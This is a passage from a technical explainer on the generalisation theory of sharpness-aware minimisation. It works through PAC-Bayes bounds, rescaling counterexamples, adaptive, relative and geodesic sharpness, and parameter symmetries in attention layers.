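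Foret and colleagues note that the exact form of C depends heavily on the details of the proof, and they replace C with an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖². SAM therefore does not minimise this bound.

### The proof

The proof starts from a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of result that David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s. It concerns a network with random weights, distributed according to some Q. Before seeing any data, one fixes another distribution P, the prior. After training, one may choose Q freely. With probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of Q satisfies

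average of L_D under Q ≤ average of L_S under Q + √( [KL(Q‖P) + log(n/δ)] / (2(n − 1)) ).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under Q of log(Q/P). It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights that were unlikely under P. Weights that tolerate imprecision have an advantage, as in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument. Here the advantage is that they allow a broader Q, which is closer to the prior P.

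Foret and colleagues let Q be the trained weights plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight. Their prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation σ_P. For these two distributions,

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [ (kσ² + ‖w‖²)/σ_P² − k + k log(σ_P²/σ²) ].

A narrow prior makes the trained weights improbable, and a wide one spreads its probability thinly. The best compromise is σ_P² = σ² + ‖w‖²/k, which gives

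KL(Q‖P) = ½ k log(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)).

But that choice depends on ‖w‖, which nobody knows before training. The proof therefore applies the PAC-Bayes bound to every value in a grid of prior variances, each smaller than the last by a factor of e^(1/k). The j-th bound fails with probability at most 6δ/(π²j²). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Some value on the grid lies within a factor of e^(1/k) of the ideal variance, which adds at most ½ to the divergence. Using many bounds at once adds at most 2 log(6n + 3k) to the log(n/δ) term, and both additions are tiny compared with k.

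So far the bound concerns average losses under noise. The squared length of the noise is σ² times a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom, which for large k stays very close to kσ². If σ = ρ/(√k + √log n), the noise is longer than ρ with probability at most 1/√n. Otherwise, the training loss at the noisy weights is at most the robust loss. Since the loss never exceeds 1, the average training loss under noise is at most the robust loss plus 1/√n. On the left-hand side, the assumption about noise allows L_D(w) to replace the average population loss. To absorb the extra 1/√n, the proof multiplies everything under the root by 4, which makes C about twice as large as in the average-loss bound.

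### The assumption about noise

Suppose a network with k = 11 million weights, about the size of the image classifier ResNet-18, trains on the n = 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.05, which Foret and colleagues recommend as a default. For illustration, let ‖w‖ be 20.

The theorem's assumption uses noise with standard deviation ρ on every weight. In the example, this noise has a total length of about ρ√k = 166, eight times the length of the weights, and would erase whatever the network had learned. A trained network easily meets the assumption in this form, because it only has to do no worse than it would with this noise added.

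The proof, however, uses noise with a standard deviation σ of about 0.000015 per weight, which gives the full noise vector a length of 0.05. For noise this small, the average change in population loss is about ½σ² times the trace of the population loss's Hessian. The assumption then roughly requires this trace to be non-negative, which the version in the theorem does not imply.

Foret and colleagues expect the condition to hold for trained networks, though not at every w. This is plausible because the training loss curves upwards on balance near a minimum, and the population loss probably does too. But nobody can verify the condition from the training set alone.

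### Why average loss gives a tighter bound

The proof uses the maximum only at the end, as an upper bound on an average. Without that last step, it bounds the average population loss under noise in terms of the average training loss under the same noise and a complexity term about half as large as C. This bound is tighter and doesn't need the assumption about noise, but it applies to the noisy network instead of the trained one.

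At a minimum of the loss, sharpness depends on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, while the average rise in loss under noise of the same total length depends on the mean eigenvalue. For the network described earlier, which has one non-zero eigenvalue out of a million, sharpness is a million times the average rise.

The theorem is therefore no evidence that worst-case sharpness matters more than average-case sharpness. Any quantity at least as large as the average loss under noise could replace the robust loss, and the inequality would still hold.

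*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) gave a bound with average-case sharpness three years before SAM. They argued that sharpness controls only one of the bound's two terms and means little without the other. In their version, the other term is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), the divergence from a prior with the same width as the noise. With the numbers above, this would give a complexity term of about 4,200. Foret and colleagues' grid of prior widths replaces the ratio with a logarithm, which greatly reduces the term, but not enough.

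### The size of the bound

For the example network, ‖w‖²/ρ² is 160,000 and its logarithm is about 12. Multiplying by 11 million, dividing by 49,999 and taking the square root gives C ≈ 51. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. The table covers larger radii.

| Radius ρ | Noise per weight, relative to a typical weight | Complexity term C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 51 |
| 1 | 5% | 36 |
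| 20 | 100% | 12 |
| 300 | 1,500% | 0.99 |

C falls below 1 only when ρ exceeds about 15 times ‖w‖, but the robust error reaches 1 at a much smaller radius. If the network classifies every training image correctly, flipping the sign of all the weights in its final layer gives the correct class the lowest score, so the training error becomes 100%. This flip moves the weights a distance of at most 2‖w‖. The robust error is therefore 1 at any radius of 2‖w‖ or more, and the bound is at least 1 even before adding C.

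At smaller radii, log(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²) is more than 0.22, so C is at least 1 whenever k is more than about 4.5 times n. No radius therefore makes this bound on the error rate informative for a classifier with a perfect training score and more than about 4.5 weights per training example. The example network has 220 weights per training image.

The PAC-Bayes complexity term is below 1 only if KL(Q‖P) is less than 2(n − 1), which here is about 100,000, or 0.009 for each of the 11 million weights. At ρ = 0.05 the actual divergence is about 6 per weight. An informative bound therefore needs a noise distribution that leaves most weights almost as uncertain as under the prior, without ruining the network's predictions. This is very hard to achieve with equal noise on every weight and a prior centred at zero.

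*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) examines the common method of adding Gaussian noise to the final weights of gradient descent and then applying a PAC-Bayes bound. It proves that this method fails for a class of convex problems, no matter how the noise is tuned, but leaves open whether other priors would do better.

### Bounds that are not vacuous

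In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks that classified a two-class version of MNIST. According to Neyshabur and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy optimised the bound itself over a family of Gaussian distributions instead of fixing the noise in advance. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, dates the practical use of PAC-Bayes in deep learning to such results. The bound in this approach is for a randomised network, so it doesn't directly apply to the network that people would use.

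More recent methods certify the original network. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) train a simpler surrogate with its own tight bound. They measure how often the surrogate and the network disagree on extra unlabelled examples. The network's error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. They apply this to networks including a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2 on product reviews, without changing how either was trained.

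Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, leave weights out of the bound altogether. They split the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them. For each image in the remaining part, they look up the training images with the most similar activations in the network's last hidden layer, and predict the majority label among these neighbours. Their bound adds up three rates, each with a small allowance for sampling error:

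- how often the neighbours predict the wrong label,
- how often the neighbours and the network disagree,
- how often this network and the one trained on all five parts disagree on unlabelled images.

The bound comes within 8.0 percentage points of the test error for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For the larger ResNet-50, it guarantees an error of at most 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100.

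The bound is tight because it uses held-out images. Counting the four-part network's own mistakes on those images would give a bound at least as tight, because the network can only be wrong where the neighbours are wrong or disagree with it. Using the neighbours does, however, show which component limits the result. Göring and colleagues also found that weight noise disturbs a network's final linear layer much more than its hidden representation. They suggest this may be why bounds based on noisy weights are so loose.

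For language models, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts roughly ten thousand features inside the network instead of its billion or so weights. The resulting bound for Gemma-2B is 13.6 bits, which is technically informative because a random guess would score 18.0, but still very loose.

The newest generalisation bounds for image models don't use sharpness, and they give tighter guarantees than the robust-loss theorem. This removes one reason for interest in the theorem, but it isn't evidence against the idea that flat solutions generalise.

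### Putting the gradient norm into the bound

Since sharpness is approximately ρ‖∇L_S(w)‖ for small ρ, it is tempting to write

L_D(w) ≤ L_S(w) + ρ‖∇L_S(w)‖ + C.

This is not a theorem, because the approximation leaves out a remainder that can be positive. The inequality can be badly wrong. Suppose the labels are random, with ten equally likely classes, and let the loss be the error rate. Every classifier then has a population loss of 0.9. Noise doesn't change this loss, so the assumption about noise holds. Yet a large enough network can fit the random training labels perfectly, as in Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' experiment.

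The error rate changes only where the predicted class of some example changes, so its gradient at a typical w is zero. The proposed inequality then reduces to L_D(w) ≤ C. No remaining term grows with ρ, and C shrinks to about 0.06 as ρ grows, for n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. The inequality would therefore put the population error at most at about 6% when it is 90%. The actual theorem avoids this mistake because the robust loss rises with the radius.

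A correct version must also bound the remainder. If the curvature is at most β in every direction throughout the ball, sharpness is at most ρ‖∇L_S(w)‖ + ½βρ², and this sum can replace sharpness in the theorem. At a minimum of L_S, however, the gradient is zero, so only ½βρ² remains, and β is itself a measure of sharpness.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version with first-order flatness, which uses the largest gradient norm in the neighbourhood and is never smaller than sharpness. For a loss between 0 and M, their Proposition 4.3 reads

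average of L_D(w + ε) ≤ L_S(w) + first-order flatness + M/√n + C′.

The average is over Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ/(√k + √log n) added to each weight. C′ is the complexity term before Foret and colleagues introduce their final factor of 4 under the root. Because the left-hand side includes the noise, the proposition needs no assumption about how the noise affects test loss.

Zhang and colleagues say that this average is close to L_D(w) because n and k are large. But the length of the noise vector stays close to ρ however large k is, so the average is close to L_D(w) only if the population loss is flat on average around w. Zhang and colleagues also set aside terms they call high-order and conclude that training loss plus first-order flatness bounds the population loss. One of those terms, C′, is about 26 in the example.

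The gradient norm in Gat, Adi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Gradient Norm in PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, is a different quantity. It measures how fast the loss changes with the input, such as the pixels of an image, and not with the weights. Their aim is to avoid assuming that the loss has a fixed maximum. Instead, they assume that for every w the average loss is at most b and the average squared gradient norm is at most g. If the inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ_y², and the classes satisfy a balance condition on the loss, then with high probability

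average of L_D under Q ≤ average of L_S under Q + λe^b gσ_y²/(2n) + [KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)]/λ,

for any fixed λ between 0 and n. A small gradient norm allows a large λ, which reduces the cost of the divergence.

Gat and colleagues call this bound more theoretical than practical because b and g must hold for every possible w. A second version lets the loss and gradient norm vary with w, but averages over weights drawn from the prior. Its gradient norms are therefore those of untrained networks. Two trained networks with the same architecture and prior get the same value, so this version cannot show that a trained network with a small gradient norm will generalise better than one with a larger norm.

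*Stabilizing Sharpness-aware Minimization Through A Simple Renormalization Strategy* (2024) raises a related objection to using the theorem to explain why SAM works. The theorem concerns the worst perturbation, whereas SAM takes a single step along the gradient, so an explanation would have to cover that step.

### Bounds with curvature

Several papers from 2024 to 2026 modify the sharpness term or the setting. *Agnostic Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) extends the robust-loss theorem from the error rate to any bounded loss. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) gives a bound with the Hessian's largest eigenvalue λ₁, under the same assumption about noise. In place of the robust loss it has

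L_S(w) + ½kσ²λ₁ + ck³σ³/6,

where c limits the size of the third derivatives. This is an honest Taylor argument, since the remainder stays in the bound. Its cost is easy to work out. If the total noise length is 0.05 and k is 11 million, the last term is about 760,000c, so c must be around a millionth or less before the bound can be useful. The eigenvalue also enters as an upper limit on an average. The noise itself raises the loss by about ½σ² times the trace, which is never more than ½kσ²λ₁.

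*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) applies the same approach to transformers. Its bound has a sharpness term proportional to σ² and a norm term that shrinks roughly as 1/σ. More noise shortens the description of the weights but raises the loss. With the best σ, the sum of the two terms falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. In one worked case the coefficient of σ² is 15,524, so σ must be very small.

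Another weakness of the original theorem is that both ‖w‖ and sharpness can change when the network's function does not. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) addresses this with a PAC-Bayes bound whose sharpness measure is unaffected by weight changes that preserve the function.

Some authors want a stronger result, in which flatness alone guarantees low population loss for every minimum below some level of sharpness. But *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that, in the models it covers, any bound that applies to all minima with a Hessian trace below a threshold becomes vacuous once the threshold is high enough.

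### Shifted test data

All the bounds so far assume that test examples come from the same source as the training examples. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) extends the robust-loss bound to test examples from a different source, for example when a network trains on photographs and then classifies sketches.

Their proof also gives the unshifted bound by a simpler route. Cover the set of allowed weights with N balls of diameter ρ, and mark the point in each ball where the population loss is highest. The marked points do not depend on the training sample, so with high probability the training loss at every one of them is close to the population loss there. The trained weights share a ball with some marked point, at a distance of at most ρ. Hence

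L_D(w) ≤ L_D(marked point) ≤ L_S(marked point) + error ≤ robust loss + error.

This argument needs the maximum but no assumption about noise. Its error term is at least as bad, though, because log N is k log(d/ρ), where d is the diameter of the set of weights. In the example with d = 40, the covering part of Cha and colleagues' error term alone is about 38. They also include the VC dimension of each ball, which the argument doesn't need because the marked points are fixed before the sample is drawn.

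When the training and test data come from different sources, their theorem adds a term to the bound: the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. If the training source contains only photographs and the test source only sketches, the event "this image is a sketch" has probability 0 under one and 1 under the other. The added term is then 1, and the bound is vacuous for any network. Flatness can lower the robust loss in this bound but not the added term, which doesn't depend on the weights.

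Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, make the penalty depend on how the network responds to its inputs. They divide the input space into K cells and let η be the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other point in the same cell. For a loss of at most M, the test loss on the new source is with high probability at most

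L_S + M × (mismatch between the cell frequencies) + 2η + 3M √( [2K log 2 + 2 log(2/δ)] / n ).

A shift that moves images within their cells adds nothing to the bound beyond 2η. Zou and colleagues then show that low sharpness limits η, where sharpness is ‖w‖² times the trace of the Hessian. They prove this for networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, under smoothness conditions on the loss.

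The difficulty is the number of cells. With M = 1 and n = 50,000, the last term reaches 1 at about 4,000 cells. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of only 12 of them produces 4,096 cells. Cells this coarse contain very different images, so η is small only if the loss hardly varies within a cell.

*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) applies Foret and colleagues' theorem at each step in a sequence of gradually shifting sources. The total bound includes the average sharpness along the sequence and a term for the weight norms. The bound requires the assumption about noise at every step.

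### Why a valid bound need not predict

An upper bound limits how bad a network can be, but it does not determine which of two networks is better. Suppose one network has a bound of 51.2 and another has a bound of 51.4. Their population losses both lie between 0 and 1, and either network could have the lower loss. To infer the order from the bounds, one would also need to know that the gap between bound and loss is about equal for both networks, and the proof does not show this.

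Ranking networks by the whole bound would mostly rank them by C. In the example, increasing ‖w‖ from 20 to 22 raises C by about 0.4, whereas the sharpness of two networks can differ by at most 1. Doubling the number of weights raises C from 51 to 73 if nothing else changes. Yet wider networks often generalise better. When Neyshabur and colleagues trained two-layer networks on MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, but adding more lowered the test error further. Their combined measure of sharpness and norm improved up to 128 units but did not explain the gains beyond that.

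Ranking by sharpness alone, without C, avoids this problem but loses the guarantee. Neyshabur and colleagues found cases where networks trained on random labels were less sharp than networks trained on true labels. They therefore considered the norm term as well. Because they did not consider the exact formula in the bound tight, they plotted average-case sharpness against the norm term for a range of noise levels instead of adding the two. At the same average-case sharpness, networks trained on random labels had larger norms.

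Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea quantitatively in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) had combined sharpness and norm into single scores modelled on the bounds, but these scores were weak at ranking networks by generalisation. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the fixed formula was partly responsible, so they used a comparison that needs no formula for trading sharpness against complexity. They compared only pairs of networks in which one was both less sharp and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap.

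The result depended strongly on the size of the perturbation. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations), they combined the weight norm with a Hessian trace adjusted for the size of each weight. The prediction was wrong for 49.5% of the pairs, no better than chance. When they instead measured the average rise in loss under noise about half as large as each weight, the prediction was wrong for 3.4%. At ρ = 0.05, the noise in Foret and colleagues' proof is only about 0.25% of a typical weight in the example above. A radius that works well for training may therefore be far too small for comparing finished networks.

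Even the larger perturbations did not always help. Cheng and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of sharpness and complexity, and for a wide residual network without batch normalisation, every one was wrong for more than a quarter of the pairs.

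## Counterexamples from rescaling the weights

The two-weight network computes the same function with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1), but the sharpness is very different. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that rescaling the weights of ordinary deep networks can likewise make the curvature arbitrarily large without changing any predictions. Since test error stays the same, sharpness as defined so far cannot determine it. Later definitions of sharpness remove this counterexample but not others.

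### How rescaling works

The argument uses ReLU, a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. For any α > 0, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z), so if we multiply all the weights and biases in one layer by α, its outputs become α times as large. Dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels the change, so the network still gives the same output for every input.

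The derivatives do change. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients for the two layers, and H₁₁ and H₂₂ the blocks of the Hessian that belong to each layer. Rescaling turns them into

g₁/α, αg₂, H₁₁/α² and α²H₂₂.

If the Hessian at a minimum is non-zero, at least one of its diagonal entries is positive. We can make that entry arbitrarily large by choosing a small enough α if it belongs to the first layer, or a large enough α if it belongs to the second. The largest eigenvalue and the trace are at least as large as any diagonal entry, so they grow too. So whenever one solution generalises better than another, some rescaled copy of the better solution is sharper than the worse one.

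Rescaling can enlarge many of the Hessian's eigenvalues, not just one. In a network with several layers, one can shrink every layer except the smallest and enlarge the smallest to compensate. Dinh and colleagues show that if the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, this rescaling can push at least r − m eigenvalues above any chosen value.

Dinh and colleagues prove a weaker result for worst-case sharpness within a fixed radius ρ. They shrink the first layer until its length is ρ, so that setting the layer to zero is a change within the radius. That change makes a network without biases output zero for every input. A ten-class classifier that outputs only zeros gives each class a probability of 1/10. Its cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, or 2.3. The robust loss of the rescaled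 network is therefore at least 2.3, however well it classifies. They could not prove a similar result for the variant of sharpness in which Keskar and colleagues searched only a random subspace.

### The two-weight example

Half the earlier loss is L = ½(ab − 1)², where a and b are the two weights. The gradient is (ab − 1)(b, a), and the Hessian has rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²). Where ab = 1, the eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The table also includes two points with ab = 1.1, where the network computes the same function but misses the target slightly.

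| Weights (a, b) | Training loss | Gradient norm | Largest eigenvalue | Sharpness at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.011 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 100.01 | 0.50 |
| (1.049, 1.049) | 0.005 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 0.027 |
| (11, 0.1) | 0.005 | 1.10 | 121.01 | 0.715 |

The gradient norm is no more reliable than the curvature. Away from the minima, where it is not zero, it can differ by a factor of seven between two sets of weights that compute the same function. In general, rescaling by α turns the squared gradient norm into ‖g₁‖²/α² + α²‖g₂‖², which a suitable α can make arbitrarily large.

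Rescaling cannot make this solution flatter than (1, 1), however, because a² + b² is never less than 2ab, so the example doesn't settle whether flat solutions generalise well. It also doesn't contradict the robust-loss theorem. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises both the robust loss and the weight norm, which loosens the bound. The two networks have the same population loss, so the tighter bound at (1, 1) applies to both.

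Dinh and colleagues also consider flatness measured as a volume. They take Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat region to be the whole connected set of weights whose loss stays within a tolerance. In the example, this set is a strip around the curve ab = 1. If ab may differ from 1 by up to c, the strip has width 2c/a in the b direction, so its area between a = 1 and a = A is 2c log A, which grows without limit as A does. By this definition, every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume if neither layer is zero, so volume cannot rank these minima.

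### Flat copies of bad solutions

Because batch normalisation gives each unit's activations a fixed variance, multiplying the weights just before such a layer by α leaves the network's output unchanged, without any adjustment to other layers. The curvature with respect to those weights falls by a factor of α². Increasing α can therefore make a network that generalises badly arbitrarily flat along these weights without improving its generalisation.

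Dinh and colleagues work this out for weight normalisation, a related method that stores each weight vector as a length and a separate direction. Every minimum in such a network has equivalent copies that are arbitrarily flat and others that are arbitrarily sharp with respect to the direction weights. This undermines the claim that flatness guarantees generalisation.

Changing the variables used to express the weights also changes sharpness. If w = 10u, the curvature with respect to u is 100 times the curvature with respect to w. More elaborate transformations can change the coordinates only inside a small ball around one chosen minimum, making it flatter or sharper than the others. A sharpness value therefore means nothing until the coordinates are fixed. This is less of a problem in practice than rescaling, because people who compare networks of one architecture normally use the same coordinates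 for all of them. Using the same coordinates doesn't remove the rescaling problem, since rescaled copies of a network exist within a single coordinate system.

### Measuring moves relative to the weights

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *ASAM*, limits the size of each move relative to the weight it changes. In its element-wise form it is

max over ‖ε/|w|‖ ≤ ρ of L_S(w + ε) − L_S(w),

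where the entries of ε/|w| are εᵢ/|wᵢ|. If rescaling multiplies a weight by α, it also multiplies the permitted moves of that weight by α. The original and rescaled networks can therefore reach exactly the same functions within the radius, and their adaptive sharpness is equal.

In the example, the permitted moves change a to a(1 + δ₁) and b to b(1 + δ₂), with δ₁² + δ₂² ≤ ρ². The new product, ab(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂), depends on a and b only through ab. At ρ = 0.1, adaptive sharpness is 0.011 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and 0.029 at both points with ab = 1.1. At the latter two points, the matching gradient norm, with each derivative multiplied by its weight, is 0.156.

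Keskar and colleagues had already let larger weights move further in their 2016 measure, which allowed each weight to move by ρ(|wᵢ| + 1). The added 1 lets even a tiny weight move by about ρ, which is why Andriushchenko and colleagues say that this measure reduces the rescaling problem without fully solving it.

Kwon and colleagues' practical version has a milder form of the same flaw because they add a small constant c to each |wᵢ| for stability. With c = 0.01, the values at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) differ by about 8% for small ρ, and those at (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) by a factor of about 2.5. The constant also appears in their version of the robust-loss theorem, whose complexity term increases with ‖w‖²/(c²ρ²). That term changes under rescaling, so the bound is not invariant even if adaptive sharpness is. The term also grows without limit as c approaches zero.

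Without the constant, a weight of exactly zero can't be perturbed, so adaptive sharpness doesn't measure how changing that weight would affect the loss. Kwon and colleagues also offer a version that scales the perturbation of every weight in a convolutional filter by the filter's norm, so a zero weight can still be perturbed unless the whole filter is zero.

### Relative flatness, normalised sharpness and the Fisher–Rao norm

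Other repairs multiply the curvature by the size of the weights. Relative flatness, from Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, applies to one layer at a time. Let W be the layer's weight matrix, with rows w₁, w₂ and so on, and let H_st be the block of second derivatives with respect to rows s and t. Then

relative flatness = sum over all s and t of (w_s · w_t) × trace of H_st.

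A larger value means a sharper solution, as with first-order flatness. Multiplying the layer by α multiplies the dot products by α² and divides the second derivatives by α². In the two-weight network, the measure is a²b² for either layer and equals 1 at both minima.

The formula comes from the identity W(φ + Aφ) = (W + WA)φ, where W is the layer's weight matrix, φ is its input and A is any matrix of suitable size. A proportional change in the features therefore has the same effect as a proportional change in the weights. Petzka and colleagues use this to connect curvature to how well a network tolerates changes in its features.

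Rescaling a single input feature of the chosen layer does change relative flatness. Suppose a layer with one output has weights (1, 1) and receives features (1, 1). With half the squared error as the loss, relative flatness is the squared length of the weights times the squared length of the features, or 4. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the output at 2 but raises relative flatness to about 102. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first rescaling each feature according to its variance over the training sample.

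Normalised sharpness, which Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts from the PAC-Bayes trade-off between noise and weight norm. A simplified version shows why this helps. Give each weight its own noise level σᵢ. The average rise in loss is ½ Σ σᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, and the norm term is proportional to Σ wᵢ²/σᵢ². Choosing the best σᵢ for every weight leaves a sum proportional to

Σ |wᵢ| √Hᵢᵢ,

which is 2|ab| in the two-weight network and so equals 2 at both minima. Tsuzuku and colleagues normalise by node instead of by weight. Kwon and colleagues point out that the method requires the weights to be at a critical point, where the gradient is zero, which makes it awkward to use during training.

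Liang and colleagues applied the Fisher–Rao norm to neural networks in 2019. The norm is wᵀFw, where w is the vector of weights and F is the Fisher information matrix. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance 1, F is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the inputs, where f is the network's output. The norm is therefore the average of (wᵀ∇f)², and wᵀ∇f is the rate at which the output changes when all weights grow in the same proportion. In the two-weight network this rate is 2ab, so the norm is (2ab)², which equals 4 at both minima.

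In a ReLU network with K layers and no biases, however, scaling up all the weights by a small fraction scales up the output by K times that fraction, so wᵀ∇f = Kf. The invariant norm is therefore K² times the average squared output. If we compute it on the training inputs, all networks of the same depth that fit the regression targets exactly get the same value, whether they generalise or not. Petzka and colleagues object more generally that the norm lacks a strong theoretical connection to generalisation.

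### Confidence and logit normalisation

With cross-entropy, a classifier can lower its loss just by becoming more confident. The softmax function turns its raw scores, or logits, into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the network already classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the last layer by a large number pushes the probabilities of the correct classes towards 1. Loss, gradient and sharpness all approach zero, but no predicted class changes. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness has this problem even in a linear model.

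With two classes, the margin z is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The table shows how multiplying the last layer's parameters by five affects an example with margin 2.

| Quantity | Original network | Last layer × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.127 | 0.000045 |
| Slope with respect to the margin | 0.119 | 0.000045 |
| Curvature with respect to the margin | 0.105 | 0.000045 |
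| Curvature with respect to a proportional change in the last layer | 0.42 | 0.0045 |
| Loss on a misclassified test example with original margin −2 | 2.13 | 10.0 |

Measuring changes relative to the weights helps only a little, because the squared weights grow by a factor of 25 while the curvature shrinks by a factor of about 2,300. The loss on any misclassified test example rises, so sharpness can fall while test error stays the same and test cross-entropy gets worse.

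The usual remedy, which Andriushchenko and colleagues credit to Tsuzuku and colleagues, divides the logits for each input by their standard deviation across the classes:

normalised logits = f(x) / √( (1/K) Σ (fᵢ(x) − average logit)² ),

where K is now the number of classes. Multiplying the last layer by a positive number, along with its biases, changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so sharpness computed from the normalised logits stays the same.

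Normalisation also changes the loss surface. With ten classes, the normalised cross-entropy cannot fall below 0.28, which a network reaches when all nine wrong classes have equal logits. With two classes, the normalised logits always differ by exactly 2, so the loss is either 0.127 for a correct prediction or 2.127 for a wrong one. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and sharpness depends only on whether some change to the weights flips a prediction. Training also minimises the original loss, so the final weights need not be at a minimum of the normalised loss. If they are not, the linear term ρ‖g‖ again dominates sharpness at small radii.

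### Softmax shifts and attention

Softmax has a further symmetry, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's weight matrix therefore leaves the model's predictions unchanged. It does not change ordinary sharpness either, because the loss surface around the new weights is the same as around the old ones, but it can change element-wise adaptive sharpness. In a two-class model with one input, fixed at 1, and weights 1 and −1, adding 10 to both weights gives 11 and 9, and their difference is still 2. But at ρ = 0.1, perturbations scaled to the size of each weight can now change that difference by up to 1.42 instead of 0.14.

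Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a related fault in how researchers use relative flatness. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer doesn't change the exact measure. But some researchers replace that measure with an upper bound that is faster to compute and contains the squared length of all the last layer's weights, so larger shifts raise the bound without limit. Even the standard statistical convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the bound, averaged over the choice of class, compared with weights that average to zero across the classes.

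Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, have much larger symmetries. Their attention layers determine how strongly one part of the input draws on another by comparing queries with keys, two linear transformations of the input. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce the queries and keys, the comparison depends on them only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q with W_Q A⁻¹ and W_K with W_K Aᵀ leaves this product unchanged for any invertible matrix A. If queries and keys have 64 numbers each, A has 4,096 free entries, while rescaling each coordinate separately has only 64 free parameters.

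Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, calculate that the symmetries of a single attention layer make half of its parameters redundant when all its matrices are square. They suspect that this is why adaptive sharpness gives inconsistent results for transformers. Andriushchenko and colleagues had shown that adaptive sharpness handles the main rescaling symmetries of vision transformers, but the attention layer's symmetries can also mix coordinates.

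For example, suppose W_Q and W_K are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors in their product. For small ρ, adaptive sharpness is ρ². Rotating both matrices by 45 degrees leaves the product unchanged but reduces adaptive sharpness to ½ρ². At the identity, only the four diagonal entries can change because the others are zero, whereas after the rotation all eight entries can. Ordinary sharpness is ρ² in both cases because rotation preserves Euclidean distances.

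| Change that preserves the network's predictions | Ordinary sharpness | Element-wise adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two hidden units | same | same |
| Multiply one ReLU layer by α and divide the next by α | changes | same |
| Rescale the weights before batch normalisation | changes | same |
| Add one vector to every row before softmax | same | changes |
| Rotate queries and keys together | same | changes |
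| Apply a general invertible matrix to queries and keys | changes | changes |

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey such symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* and note that a large network inherits the symmetries of all its parts. *The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) points out that many language models break much of the symmetry by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on each word's position. The matrix A must then commute with every such rotation. If each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed, A can only rotate and scale within pairs, which leaves it 64 free parameters instead of 4,096.

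Da Silva and colleagues propose geodesic sharpness, which treats each set of equivalent networks as a single point in a new space. They define a distance that A does not change and exclude moves that only turn one network into an equivalent one. They then search along geodesics, the counterpart of straight lines in a curved space. In the two-weight network, these paths multiply a and b by the same factor, and the measure is ½(e^(√2ρ) − 1)². At ρ = 0.1 it equals 0.0115 at both minima, slightly above adaptive sharpness.

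For attention, they know of no exact formula for the geodesics, so they use a second-order approximation. Their distance also requires each matrix to have linearly independent columns. Trained matrices may not, so they add a small constant, which again makes the invariance approximate, though they find it hardly affects their results. More than one distance is possible, and they test two. Invariance is also not enough for prediction, because the correlation between geodesic sharpness and the generalisation gap was positive on one task and negative on another.

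### Whether training reaches rescaled solutions

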